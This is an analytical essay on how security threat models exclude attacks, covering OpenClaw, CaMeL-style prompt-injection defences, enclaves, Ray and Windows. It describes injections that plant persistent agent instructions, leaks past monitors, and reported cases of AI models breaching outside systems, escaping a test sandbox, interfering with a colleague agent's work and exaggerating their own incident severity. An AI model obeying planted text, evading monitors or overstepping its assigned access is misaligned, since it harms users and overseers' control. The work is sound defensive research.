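In MITRE's fourth case, from 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack using a malicious web page. Text on the page caused the model to run a script without approval. The script planted instructions that the agent would load in future sessions, so the attacker could keep sending the agent new commands from a remote server.

This exposes a problem with one of the later exclusions. The developers reject reports that require write access to the agent's memory files, arguing that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the boundary around the trusted operator. That reasoning works for a human intruder, but the model, which the developers don't trust, also helps to decide what goes into the files. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in memory in the same way, with no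 record of how far to trust each one. Text from a stranger's web page could therefore reach the memory even if the stranger had no access to the computer.

MITRE also rated how mature each technique was. It marked prompt injection as "demonstrated", and marked malicious skills and data theft through an agent's tools as "realized", meaning that attackers had used them in real attacks. The ratings cover attacks anywhere, so a "realized" rating does not establish that OpenClaw users were among the victims.

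OpenClaw's developers excluded prompt injection from reports because they had no cure for it. The designers of TLS 1.2 had thought their timing leak infeasible to exploit, but OpenClaw's developers rated prompt injection critical within days of creating the exclusion list. They continued to offer the feature that made it dangerous, the agent's freedom to act, which is also what attracts people to OpenClaw. Shea-Blymyer told Fortune that more access makes such agents "more fun and interesting" and also more dangerous.

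### The maintainers' case

In their policy, OpenClaw's developers call the project a "labor of love" with no budget for paying people who find flaws. They receive many reports of theoretical problems from automated scanners and AI tools. Their requirements for reports grew along with the list of exclusions. Anyone reporting a flaw must now demonstrate its impact, propose a fix and explain why the exclusions do not apply.

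The project was receiving large numbers of proposed changes as well as reports. In GitHub's interview, maintainers described contributors who had each opened hundreds of changes with automated tools. Some people copied other contributors' work to earn a reputation in the project, which the maintainers had been using to decide whom to trust. The maintainers have thousands of reports and proposals to sort, and a short list of automatic rejections leaves them more time for the serious ones.

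The requirement to propose a fix is harder to defend. It filters out careless reports, as intended, but someone can find a serious flaw without knowing how to repair a large and unfamiliar program. The developers give reports without a proposed fix lower priority, so they may be slow to notice some serious flaws.

OpenClaw's developers have also had trouble with safer defaults. When they restricted which files the agent could use, people complained, and when they loosened the restrictions, they risked security incidents. Steinberger called finding the right balance "a hard game". The security guide describes OpenClaw as "both a product and an experiment" and warns that no setup is perfectly secure.

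These are good reasons for a reporting exclusion but weaker ones for running commands without approval by default, because the developers can change a default without solving prompt injection. In February, they recommended in their own threat model that OpenClaw use the sandbox by default.

### How things stand now

Screening on ClawHub has improved the most. The marketplace now examines each skill's code, has a language model review it for risky behaviour, and can send the skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. A publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old. The developers acknowledge that attackers can still disguise code in new ways, and that two of the checks work only if the marketplace's operator has set them up. An installed skill still has the agent's privileges, and a sandbox for skills remains among the most urgent recommendations.

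OpenClaw 2.0 followed in late August. According to TechSpot, it keeps passwords out of the chat history and the model's input, shows where a plugin came from before the owner installs it, and cancels an approval if an automated task later changes its behaviour. The sandbox was still off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the new secrets store does not encrypt its contents on disk. In February, the developers had identified unencrypted login tokens as a high risk.

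In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers had fixed all the actionable ones. Some of the vulnerabilities arose because OpenClaw checked permissions at the start of a task but did not apply those limits to later steps. The results are encouraging about the code's quality, but less so about prompt injection, which the developers do not count as a vulnerability on its own.

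The developers also describe the defaults inconsistently. According to the trust page, the agent asks before running any command not on an approved list, whereas according to the trust model, it runs commands without asking. A diagram in the current threat model labels the sandbox as the default, but the policy and the reports on version 2.0 describe it as switched off. Some of these pages may describe older versions, but an owner who relied on the wrong one would expect protection that isn't there.

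OpenClaw's developers have widened the group of people they expect to share a gateway. They once recommended a single user per gateway, but according to the documentation they now also support "a team whose members trust each other", and version 2.0 lets several people work in one session. They kept the rule that operators are not protected from each other. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can read every conversation on its gateway, including those of other users. A hostile email to one member of a team could therefore expose a colleague's conversations, even if everyone on the team is trustworthy.

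## Defences against prompt injection and what they assume

OpenClaw's developers excluded most prompt injection from their reports because they couldn't make a language model reliably ignore hostile text. Many researchers now accept that limit and try to build agents that stay safe even when the model obeys the attacker. These defences have their own threat models, and a developer who adopts a defence also inherits its exclusions.

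The case against relying on the model alone is strong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which attackers who knew how each of twelve published defences worked broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero. In another test, which used Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, as a coding agent, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The designers of TLS 1.2 made a related mistake when they judged a leak by its size without limiting the number of attempts.

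### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed CaMeL, which connects two language models with ordinary software. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Tuesday's meeting and email a summary to Dana.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the user's files. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Dana.
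2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes as a value that the planning model never sees.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so if the notes contain an instruction to email someone else, the most it can do is write a bad summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a security policy, which might forbid sending a private document to anyone who doesn't already have access to it.

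The first three steps protect the sequence of actions, because the planning model chooses it before the agent opens the notes. The fourth is needed because an attacker may still influence the values. If the user had asked the agent to send the notes to "whoever chaired the meeting", the recipient would come from the notes themselves, and a false name in them could redirect the email without changing the plan.

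CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. An undefended agent completed 84%, and CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens. CaMeL has much more difficulty with tasks that the agent has to work out as it goes. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites a benchmark of such tasks on which CaMeL completed none.

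The CaMeL paper states several limits. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a user who pastes in hostile text defeats the separation. It also doesn't cover attacks that alter text without triggering a forbidden action. For example, the notes could make the quarantined model write a false summary, and Dana would receive it because the policy allows sending Dana a summary. The paper also demonstrates side channels in CaMeL itself. If a program behaves differently depending on a private value, anyone who sees the difference can learn something about that value, even if the program never sends it.

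### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL trusts the user's request, which becomes a problem when agents give each other work, because the "user" may then be another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the coordinator to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

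Each agent kept to its own rules, and the coordinator and the database agent followed the same plans as without the attack. But the coordinator put the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

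Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted content, some request will let that content shape an agent's plan. They assumed only that agents can write fairly ordinary plans, such as ones that use one tool's result in a request to another.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter stops an agent from putting anything that came from a tool into the instruction channel, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and defence:

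| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Ordinary CaMeL already stopped all but about nine of 4,745 attacks (0.2% succeeded). All the successful attacks crossed between agents in the way described above. But the benchmark may understate the danger. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public test.

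The defence reduces task success more for weaker models. On 112 tasks from a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data and then needed a step the plan didn't contain.

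The researchers set no security policies in these experiments, so the results measure how well multi-CaMeL protects the plan, but not whether it stops leaks within an approved plan. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes. The current interpreter also sometimes fails to track that a value depends on an untrusted condition, so hostile data might still reach the instruction channel.

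### An attacker who sees when each step happens

It is hard to define a leak for an agent whose job includes telling people things. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, does it by comparison with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same security checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. In simplified form, the real agent is "relatively secure" if

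*L*(real agent) ⊆ *L*(reference agent)

where *L* is the set of all pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart. Suppose an assistant sends its owner's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the same availability adds no leak, but one that also obtains a password reset code does. The idea comes from research on Spectre, in which the reference is a processor that never runs instructions speculatively.

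Dongol considers one attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages, and another who also sees when each step happens. The second is realistic, since an observer can measure the timing of an agent's encrypted traffic. One example shows why the difference matters. The owner approves the exact wording of a reply, and the security monitor lets the agent send that wording once. An injected instruction tells the agent to send a private value instead:

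- If the private value differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks the injected message and the reply goes out at its planned time.
- If they happen to be identical, the injected message goes out one step early and the monitor blocks the planned one as a repeat.

The recipient gets the same single message in both cases, so the first attacker learns nothing. The second attacker learns from the timing whether the private value matches the reply. This leak is small, but it occurs even though the owner approved every word the agent sent.

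Dongol analysed 25 small example agents with computer-checked proofs. Ten were secure, nine leaked, and the security of the other six depended on what the attacker could see or what the model and any injected instructions could do. Many of the secure verdicts cover only one attack. In a design with labels like CaMeL's, the agent was secure however the quarantined model behaved. This was only because the monitor refused every reply that contained private data, including the honest one. If attackers could see the refused requests, they could still learn secrets.

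A second example with the same kind of labels leaked information. Its plan sent the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, and an injection could make that answer depend on the user's notes. Neither number is private, so both passed the check. CaMeL has a stricter mode, meant to close this channel, that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol has not yet analysed this mode.

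Relative security can allow an injection to leak more than the agent's job requires. Suppose the job includes telling a stranger whether a single guess at a PIN is correct. An injection that reveals the whole PIN still counts as relatively secure, because for any two PINs, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol points out this weakness and gives a stricter definition that avoids it.

The proofs also show that combining secure capabilities can make an agent insecure. One example agent is secure if it can only read email or only fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both. Users of desktop extensions face the same problem when they approve each tool separately.

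Dongol lists seven conditions that a real system must meet for the proofs to apply. For example, the model must reach tools only through the monitor, and outsiders must not be able to write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts strangers' invitations, such as the one people connected to Claude Desktop, therefore doesn't count as trusted. The proofs don't cover agents that run the basic agent loop, in which the model chooses each action as it goes.

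### What nine papers leave out

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) give each coding agent a list of files and commands it may use, and fix the overall limits before any agent reads the project's contents. Planted instructions took effect in 3 of 75 test runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three weaker arrangements. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, about as many as before.

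*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each action against rules about everything that may have influenced it. The system in *APEX* (2026) turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted effects. It reduced attack success to zero on five of six benchmarks and to 0.56% on the sixth. Sequeira and Iqbal's system learns what an agent normally does from its earlier runs, and blocks about 94% of the injections that would otherwise succeed.

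In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look inside the model for the text that guided a decision, then check whether the source of that text had the authority to guide it. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses threats to OpenClaw and possible defences, from installation to execution.

The table compares these six papers with the two studies above and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. It is a reading of nine selected papers, not a survey of the field. A dash means the paper's threat model has no clear position.

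| Paper | User | Model | Tools | Policy | Operating system and hardware | Side channels | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Trusted | Planner trusted, reader untrusted | Results untrusted | None set in tests | — | Some leaks remain | Covered in a hierarchy |
| Dongol | Trusted | Planner trusted, reader untrusted | Poisoned tools excluded | Trusted | — | Excluded, apart from step timing | Excluded |
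| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | May set the policy | Untrusted | Mostly untrusted | Trusted | Operating system trusted | Included as a goal | — |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Sets the policy | Untrusted | Results may be hostile | Trusted | — | — | Covered |
| Bouras and colleagues | Trusted | Requests untrusted | Results untrusted | Trusted | Separate sandbox needed | All confidentiality excluded | Sub-agents covered |
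| *APEX* | Trusted | Open to manipulation | Registered interfaces trusted, content untrusted | Gaps in the user's authorisation excluded | — | — | — |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | Trusted | Trusted until manipulated | Code trusted, outside services untrusted | Learned from past runs | — | — | — |
| Gao and colleagues | Trusted | "Honest but vulnerable" | Untrusted | Set for each deployment | — | — | — |
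| Deng and colleagues | Some may be hostile | Weights trusted | Plug-ins untrusted | — | Both trusted | Hardware ones excluded | — |

The dashes are as important as the declared exclusions. Only Deng and colleagues state that they trust the hardware, although all of these defences depend on it. This omission is minor for an agent on its owner's laptop, but more serious for a company that runs agents on rented servers and relies on enclaves to protect them, because cheap equipment has defeated several kinds of enclave.

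Several designers, like CaMeL's, exclude attacks that only alter the agent's text. Sequeira and Iqbal leave out injections that make an agent summarise an email wrongly or add a phishing link to its answer, because the agent calls no tool that their system could block. *APEX* excludes a similar case, in which the user has authorised a reply based on an email thread and the attacker controls only what the reply says. A system that checks actions can reasonably exclude these attacks, but the person who reads the summary may then pay a false invoice or click the link, and that harmful action happens where no one is monitoring.

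Most of the papers also assume that the user can be trusted, so they don't cover a user who pastes in a stranger's text. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that treats even the user's instructions as untrusted by default. This covers pasted text, but the system then needs another way to establish what the user has authorised.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested defences outside the model against fixed sets of attacks, the same method that had made the twelve broken defences look strong. They tested one of the newer systems, Progent, which checks every tool call against rules. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one hand-written adaptive attack. The tests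 of *APEX* also included attacks adapted to the defence, and none succeeded.

### The "honest but vulnerable" agent

Gao and colleagues assume that an agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not intentionally violate its user's goals but may mistake hostile text for an instruction. Sequeira and Iqbal assume much the same, in that they trust the model but accept that an attacker may compromise it while it runs.

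The assumption affects what a defence can detect. Gao and colleagues' system classifies an action as malicious only if it finds outside text that guided the action and came from a source without enough authority. If an agent does something harmful that no outside text prompted, the system lets the action through.

In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, recounts that Claude models in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations reached systems they had been told were inaccessible. They compromised three outside organisations, wrongly believing that everything they could access was in scope. OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the OpenAI case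 as an example of agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them.

Both incidents happened in tests, and the OpenAI models had reduced safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a normally configured agent would do this. The Claude models' false belief looks more like a mistake than a deliberate betrayal. But a defence that looks only for an attacker's text could miss either kind of behaviour. Developers need to justify any assumption that an agent stays within its limits unless someone misleads it.

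### Agents that exceed their assigned work

Kanchi studied a milder problem under controlled conditions. Companies often give agents permissions for a whole system but assign each one only part of the work, so an agent may be able to change things that belong to a colleague. The study tested whether agents would do so when nobody had attacked them or told them to interfere.

In the main experiment, two copies of the same model each prepared a software release on shared machines before a deadline. Each had a written record of its own responsibilities, but could also cancel or restart the other's jobs. Some agents were rewarded for their own result, and others for beating their colleague:

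reward = 50 + (own score − colleague's score) / 2

Under this competitive rule, an agent that expected to score 0 against a colleague's 100 would get a reward of 0. If it ruined the colleague's release, both would score 0 and its reward would rise to 50.

Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included interfering with the colleague's work, and whether it stated what the agent would gain. The permissions and tools never changed. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered:

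| Reward | Interference in the list of actions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed, with the gain stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, with the gain stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents in these tests misbehaved only when the software listed the action as an option. A developer might create this condition by listing, for convenience, every action that an agent's permissions allow. In an earlier, smaller experiment, however, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs in which the action was not listed.

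The study was designed so that interference helped an agent, and the agent that started behind never finished its own release, so the results do not show that agents gave up a workable honest strategy. Newer models also behaved better. In the second environment, a queue of security incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of ten runs when the list stated the effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in ten runs each, though ten runs are too few to rule out a rate as high as 26%. When these two models explained why they had declined, they mostly cited harm or unfairness to the other agent, and much less often said that the work was not theirs. They might therefore still exceed their assignment when doing so seems harmless.

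In a version of the incident queue where both agents had time to finish, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with a colleague's work in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24. Two defences both reduced this to zero. One was ordinary software that refused any action on a colleague's work, and the other was a second model that reviewed each action before it was taken. The number of runs in which the colleague missed an avoidable deadline fell from 15 with Claude and 14 with DeepSeek to no more than one.

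Neither defence covered an agent that exaggerated the severity of its own incident to jump the queue. This happened in five of the defended runs, and in one of them the colleague missed the deadline. The agent was permitted to change its own record, and the harm came from the content of the change, as with CaMeL's false summary.

### Designs that do not trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the opposite position to "honest but vulnerable". It assumes nothing about the model's behaviour and treats the model as a potential attacker of the security software itself, much as an operating system has to withstand a hostile program. The aim is to block forbidden actions whether they result from an attacker's text, a mistake or the model's own objectives. The defence instead depends on trusting the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the software that enforces it.

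Restricting what an agent can do is the safer starting point when it has powerful tools, because the developer does not have to predict why it might misbehave. Bouras and colleagues propose separate permissions for each agent. An agent that is only allowed to run tests then cannot edit the source code, whatever prompted it to try. It can still misuse the permissions it has, and the tests themselves may run hostile code, so the developers still need a sandbox.

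However, a policy can bring back the trust that the threat model removed. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted, but their main example blocks a message only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The message goes to someone outside the organisation.
- Untrusted content may have influenced it.
- It may contain sensitive information.

This rule would allow an agent to send out a secret if it had read nothing untrusted, because the second condition would not be met. The policy's author could remove that condition, but the rule would then also block every legitimate message that contains sensitive information, such as a contract sent to a client. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully represents the user's intent, and treat any harm it permits as out of scope.

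Even Dongol's threat model, which lets the attacker choose which text the model obeys and when, requires those choices to be fixed in advance. The proofs therefore do not cover a model that uses a secret or the monitor's responses to decide when to act, such as one that tests the monitor and adjusts its behaviour.

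## Do attackers go where the exclusions are?

Each of the eight designs left something out of scope, and researchers or criminals later found attacks that exploited most of those exclusions. The cases can't establish that attackers look for exclusions and target them, but comparing them gives some idea of why exclusions fail.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | What the designers left out | In writing? | Reason given | What changed | Harm so far | Who is at risk | What the owners did next |
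|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing channels | Timing leaks from table lookups and record checks; message length | Yes | Leak absent or too small to use, or a matter for applications | Repeated measurements; chatbots that stream answers | Laboratory | Users of encrypted services | TLS 1.3 dropped the weak design; some chatbot providers added padding |
| Spectre | Traces left by discarded instructions | No | None | Researchers combined speculation with known side channels | Laboratory, with little sign of criminal use | Anyone who runs untrusted code, including web pages | Chromium gave each website its own process |
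| Enclaves | Physical attacks on a running server's memory | Yes | Speed (Intel); difficulty of the attack (AMD) | Use in other people's data centres; cheaper equipment | Laboratory | Cloud customers, users of blockchain services | Both kept the exclusion; Intel explained its limits more clearly |
| Software supply chains | Malicious source code, compromised dependencies, lookalike names | Yes | A build record can't judge code; later versions might | Attackers got into official builds and repositories | Real | Developers who installed packages, and their employers | SLSA added a source track; GitHub changed defaults |
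| Ray | Access from untrusted networks | Yes | Users' responsibility | Users put clusters on the internet | Real | Cluster owners | Anyscale added authentication, at first optional |
| MCP and desktop extensions | What approved local tools do, alone or together | Partly | Responsibility of users and application developers | Mixed tools in one session; web services that launch local tools | Demonstrations | Users and operators of services | Anthropic kept the design; some developers patched their products |
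| OpenClaw | Public exposure, prompt injection, use against the documentation | Yes | None at first | Rapid spread to ordinary users | Real for malicious skills, otherwise demonstrations | Owners | The developers added conditions and better screening of skills |
| Defences against prompt injection | Misleading text, most side channels, sometimes other agents | Mostly | Outside what the design can check | Agents began giving each other work | Laboratory | Future users | Researchers proposed extensions such as multi-CaMeL |

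Three of the eight cases include confirmed criminal use: supply chains, Ray and OpenClaw's skills. In the other five, the public evidence comes almost entirely from researchers.

Designers had put seven of the eight exclusions at least partly in writing, so writing an exclusion down doesn't prevent attacks. The proportion is weak evidence of how often designers write exclusions down, because written ones are much easier to find and study than tacit assumptions.

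Exclusions mostly put people at risk other than those who chose them. Criminals took computing power from the owners of exposed Ray clusters, while Anyscale heard of no related attacks on its own customers. Designers who aren't harmed by a mistaken exclusion may have less reason to revisit it.

### Four explanations

**Attacks became easier.** This explanation fits enclaves best, because the equipment for attacking a running machine's memory fell from a reported $170,000 to under $1,000. It partly fits TLS 1.2, where researchers found a better way to use a signal that the protocol's designers had thought too weak to exploit. In most of the other cases, the attack was easy from the start. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the code in the second Ray campaign, which may have saved the attackers work, but anyone who could reach an open cluster could already run programs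 on it.

**The system moved to a setting it was not designed for.** Almost any successful system ends up somewhere its designers didn't picture, so a stricter test is whether the designers had named the conditions under which their exclusion was safe, and whether the attack happened outside those conditions. Ray passes because its documentation required a controlled network. OpenClaw's exposed gateways also pass, as does CaMeL when the "user" it trusts is another agent. Enclaves fail because Intel itself sold the server version to cloud companies. TLS 1.3 fails because its designers left padding to applications of every kind, including chatbots.

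**Two parties each assumed that the other was responsible.** The MCP disputes look like this, since the protocol's maintainers, application developers and users can each hold someone else responsible. A vendor writes that users must isolate their clusters or that applications must pad their messages, but the users and application developers rarely write down what they believed. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether they thought the vendor had dealt with a problem or knew about it and didn't bother, because they would behave the same way in both cases. Several chatbot providers declined to add padding even after researchers had told them about the leak, so a misunderstanding can't fully explain their inaction.

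Customers of services built on enclaves, and many OpenClaw owners, probably never saw what the threat models excluded. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that Ray users often deploy it "without heeding this warning", which could mean that they missed the warning or that they ignored it, and nobody seems to have asked them which.

Neither Spectre nor the AES evaluators' mistake about table lookups fits any of the four, because in both cases the designers were wrong from the start.

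Prompt injection against OpenClaw departs from the pattern for a different reason. Its developers understood the danger and excluded the attack from vulnerability reports because they had no fix. Part of the TanStack compromise exploited gaps that SLSA's highest build level would have closed, so that part did not depend on an exclusion.

### Windows administrators and the Lazarus group

The eight cases all come from one selection, so a case from outside it helps test the idea. In January 2019, Microsoft added the step from administrator to kernel to its list of things that are not security boundaries. Microsoft reasons that administrators can already turn off a computer's protections and remove its updates.

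Attackers want to take this step anyway, because code with kernel access can blind security software that an administrator can't easily stop. The North Korean hacking group Lazarus has a tool for this called FudModule. According to Microsoft, the group has used it since October 2021, at first by exploiting drivers with known flaws. A driver is software that runs inside the kernel, often to operate a device, and an attacker with administrator rights can install an old, flawed one and use it to get into the kernel.

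*Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit* (Vojtěšek, 2024) reports that researchers at the security company Avast caught Lazarus using a previously unknown flaw, CVE-2024-21338, in a driver that comes with Windows. The group no longer had to bring its own driver, which security software might notice. FudModule then tried to suspend processes belonging to Microsoft Defender and two other security products.

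Avast reported the flaw in August 2023 and Microsoft patched it in February 2024. Microsoft's first advisory didn't list the flaw as exploited, but the company corrected this later that month (SecurityWeek, 2024).

This is an imperfect example of an excluded attack forcing the vendor to act. The flaw was open to local service, a Windows account with fewer privileges than an administrator, but not to administrators directly. Lazarus already had administrator rights and impersonated that account. Vojtěšek thinks the flaw "may only barely meet" Microsoft's criteria for a patch, so Microsoft could fix it without giving up the exclusion, and the criteria allow exceptions anyway.

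Critics find Microsoft's position confusing. Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, points out that Microsoft disclaims this boundary but defends it with several protections, including a blocklist of vulnerable drivers. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reports that researchers at the security company SafeBreach go further, arguing that the narrow definition leaves computers open to rootkits.

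Vojtěšek gives the better answer to both. Attackers can still get into the kernel through flawed drivers, so promising a security boundary would give users a false sense of security. But the protections have made getting in harder, and they may be why Lazarus went to the trouble of finding a new flaw.

Microsoft also now relies less on the exclusion. It applies the exclusion only to the ordinary Windows kernel, not to the Secure Kernel, a separate, better protected component that it added to the criteria in October 2024. In May 2026 it added a feature meant to stop even an administrator from copying out certain cryptographic keys, and it intends to patch ways around it.

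Lazarus wanted to disable security software and could do that from the kernel, whether or not Microsoft had excluded this step. The case therefore doesn't show that the group chose the step because it was excluded.

### Exclusions that have held

The eight cases made good subjects because something had gone wrong in them. To find out whether attackers favour exclusions, someone would have to compare two rates:

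relative risk = (attacked exclusions / all exclusions) ÷ (attacked in-scope threats / all in-scope threats)

The eight cases include only exclusions that were attacked. Eight failures would be a rate of 40% if designers had written 20 exclusions of this kind, but 0.8% if they had written 1,000. There seems to be no count of exclusions, and those that hold are hard to collect because nobody publishes reports of attacks that didn't happen.

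Some exclusions have clearly held, though. AES offers no protection against an attacker who can try all 2^128 keys, but a billion machines each trying a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The Chromium developers' exclusion of crashes near address zero looks sound, as long as operating systems keep that memory empty. Even the exclusion in Ray held for people who isolated their clusters as Ray's developers had asked.

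Outsiders can check the basis for both the AES and Chromium exclusions. That doesn't make an exclusion correct, since outsiders could also check the statement about table lookups, which was mistaken.

### How many recorded flaws attackers exploit

VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the software flaws catalogued in 2025 by the end of that year. If an attack is unimportant because only researchers have carried it out, then most recorded software flaws are unimportant too.

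The share rises as flaws get older. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, estimated it from a public forecasting system that gives each flaw a probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. They combined the forecasts for successive periods, in simplified form, as

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is one period's forecast and *P* is the probability that someone has seen at least one attempt to exploit the flaw. Small forecasts add up. For one flaw in a WordPress plugin, no single forecast was above 0.16, but 20 of them together gave 0.70.

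| Flaws published since | Number of flaws | Estimated share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 66,125 | 1.5% |
| February 2022 | 94,440 | 4.7% |
| April 2021 | 112,754 | 8.7% |
| The start of the catalogue | 273,979 | 14.6% |

Mell and Spring warn that the forecasts for older flaws are less accurate and that the margin of error is unknown. The formula also treats the periods as independent, which may exaggerate the result. The underlying data includes failed attempts.

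More recent counts also give a low figure. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that became known as exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that time. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and fell mainly because people are recording far more flaws. Many of the 495 were published earlier, so 1.4% is not the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually use. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate this ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

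Of the 495 flaws Garrity lists, 28 (about 6%) were in AI systems, including agents and tools for spreading work over many machines. This confirms that criminals attack such products, but Garrity doesn't sort the flaws by whether the vendor had declared them out of scope.

These catalogues can't easily be sorted that way because they tend to omit excluded cases. In November 2025, VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to Ray's shipping with authentication turned off. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck withdrew the number six days later, after a dispute process found that it did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. It also conflicted with an older, disputed entry for Ray, which is still in the catalogue. A vendor's exclusion can therefore determine whether an attack is counted, so we can learn very little about exclusions from a low exploitation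 rate for recorded flaws.

### Breaches that need no exclusion

Attackers can find plenty to exploit without looking for exclusions in threat models. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in its 2025 data began with a software flaw, the most common entry point. A third of the newly exploited flaws that Garrity counted were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. SecurityBrief describes a review in which memory errors and command injection were especially common among exploited flaws. Vendors generally accept such mistakes as bugs and fix them.

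This is a serious objection to the idea that exclusions attract attackers. It would be stronger if the figures separated flaws that were in scope from those that weren't. Some of the other breaches probably did pass through exclusions. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 13% of breaches began with the abuse of login credentials, and many programs, like Chrome, don't try to defend against someone who has logged in as the user. Verizon also found a third party involved in 48% of breaches, and threat models often leave third parties responsible for their own security. These figures don't show what the designers of the breached systems had excluded.

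### Whether a published exclusion helps attackers

If attackers looked for exclusions, publishing them would be risky. There is good evidence that attackers act quickly on published flaws. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks on decoy copies of a medical records program began within 24 hours of five flaws receiving CVE numbers. More than 1,000 attacks followed in 23 days, from only 12 internet addresses.

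However, those records described particular flaws in a particular program. Most exclusions are much less useful to an attacker. People who write malware learn nothing from "We do not defend against malware running as the user", though a customer might. Attackers can also find weaknesses by testing for them. The criminals in the second Ray campaign sent harmless test jobs across the internet to see which servers would run them, and this would have worked whether or not Ray's developers had documented the danger.

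Ray is also the case where publication could have helped attackers most, because its documentation said that anyone who reached the job service could run any code. It isn't known whether the first attackers learned this from the documentation, the researchers' report or experiment. Cluster owners could learn from the same sentence what they had to prevent, and without it they would have had even less chance of protecting themselves.

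### Frequency and cause

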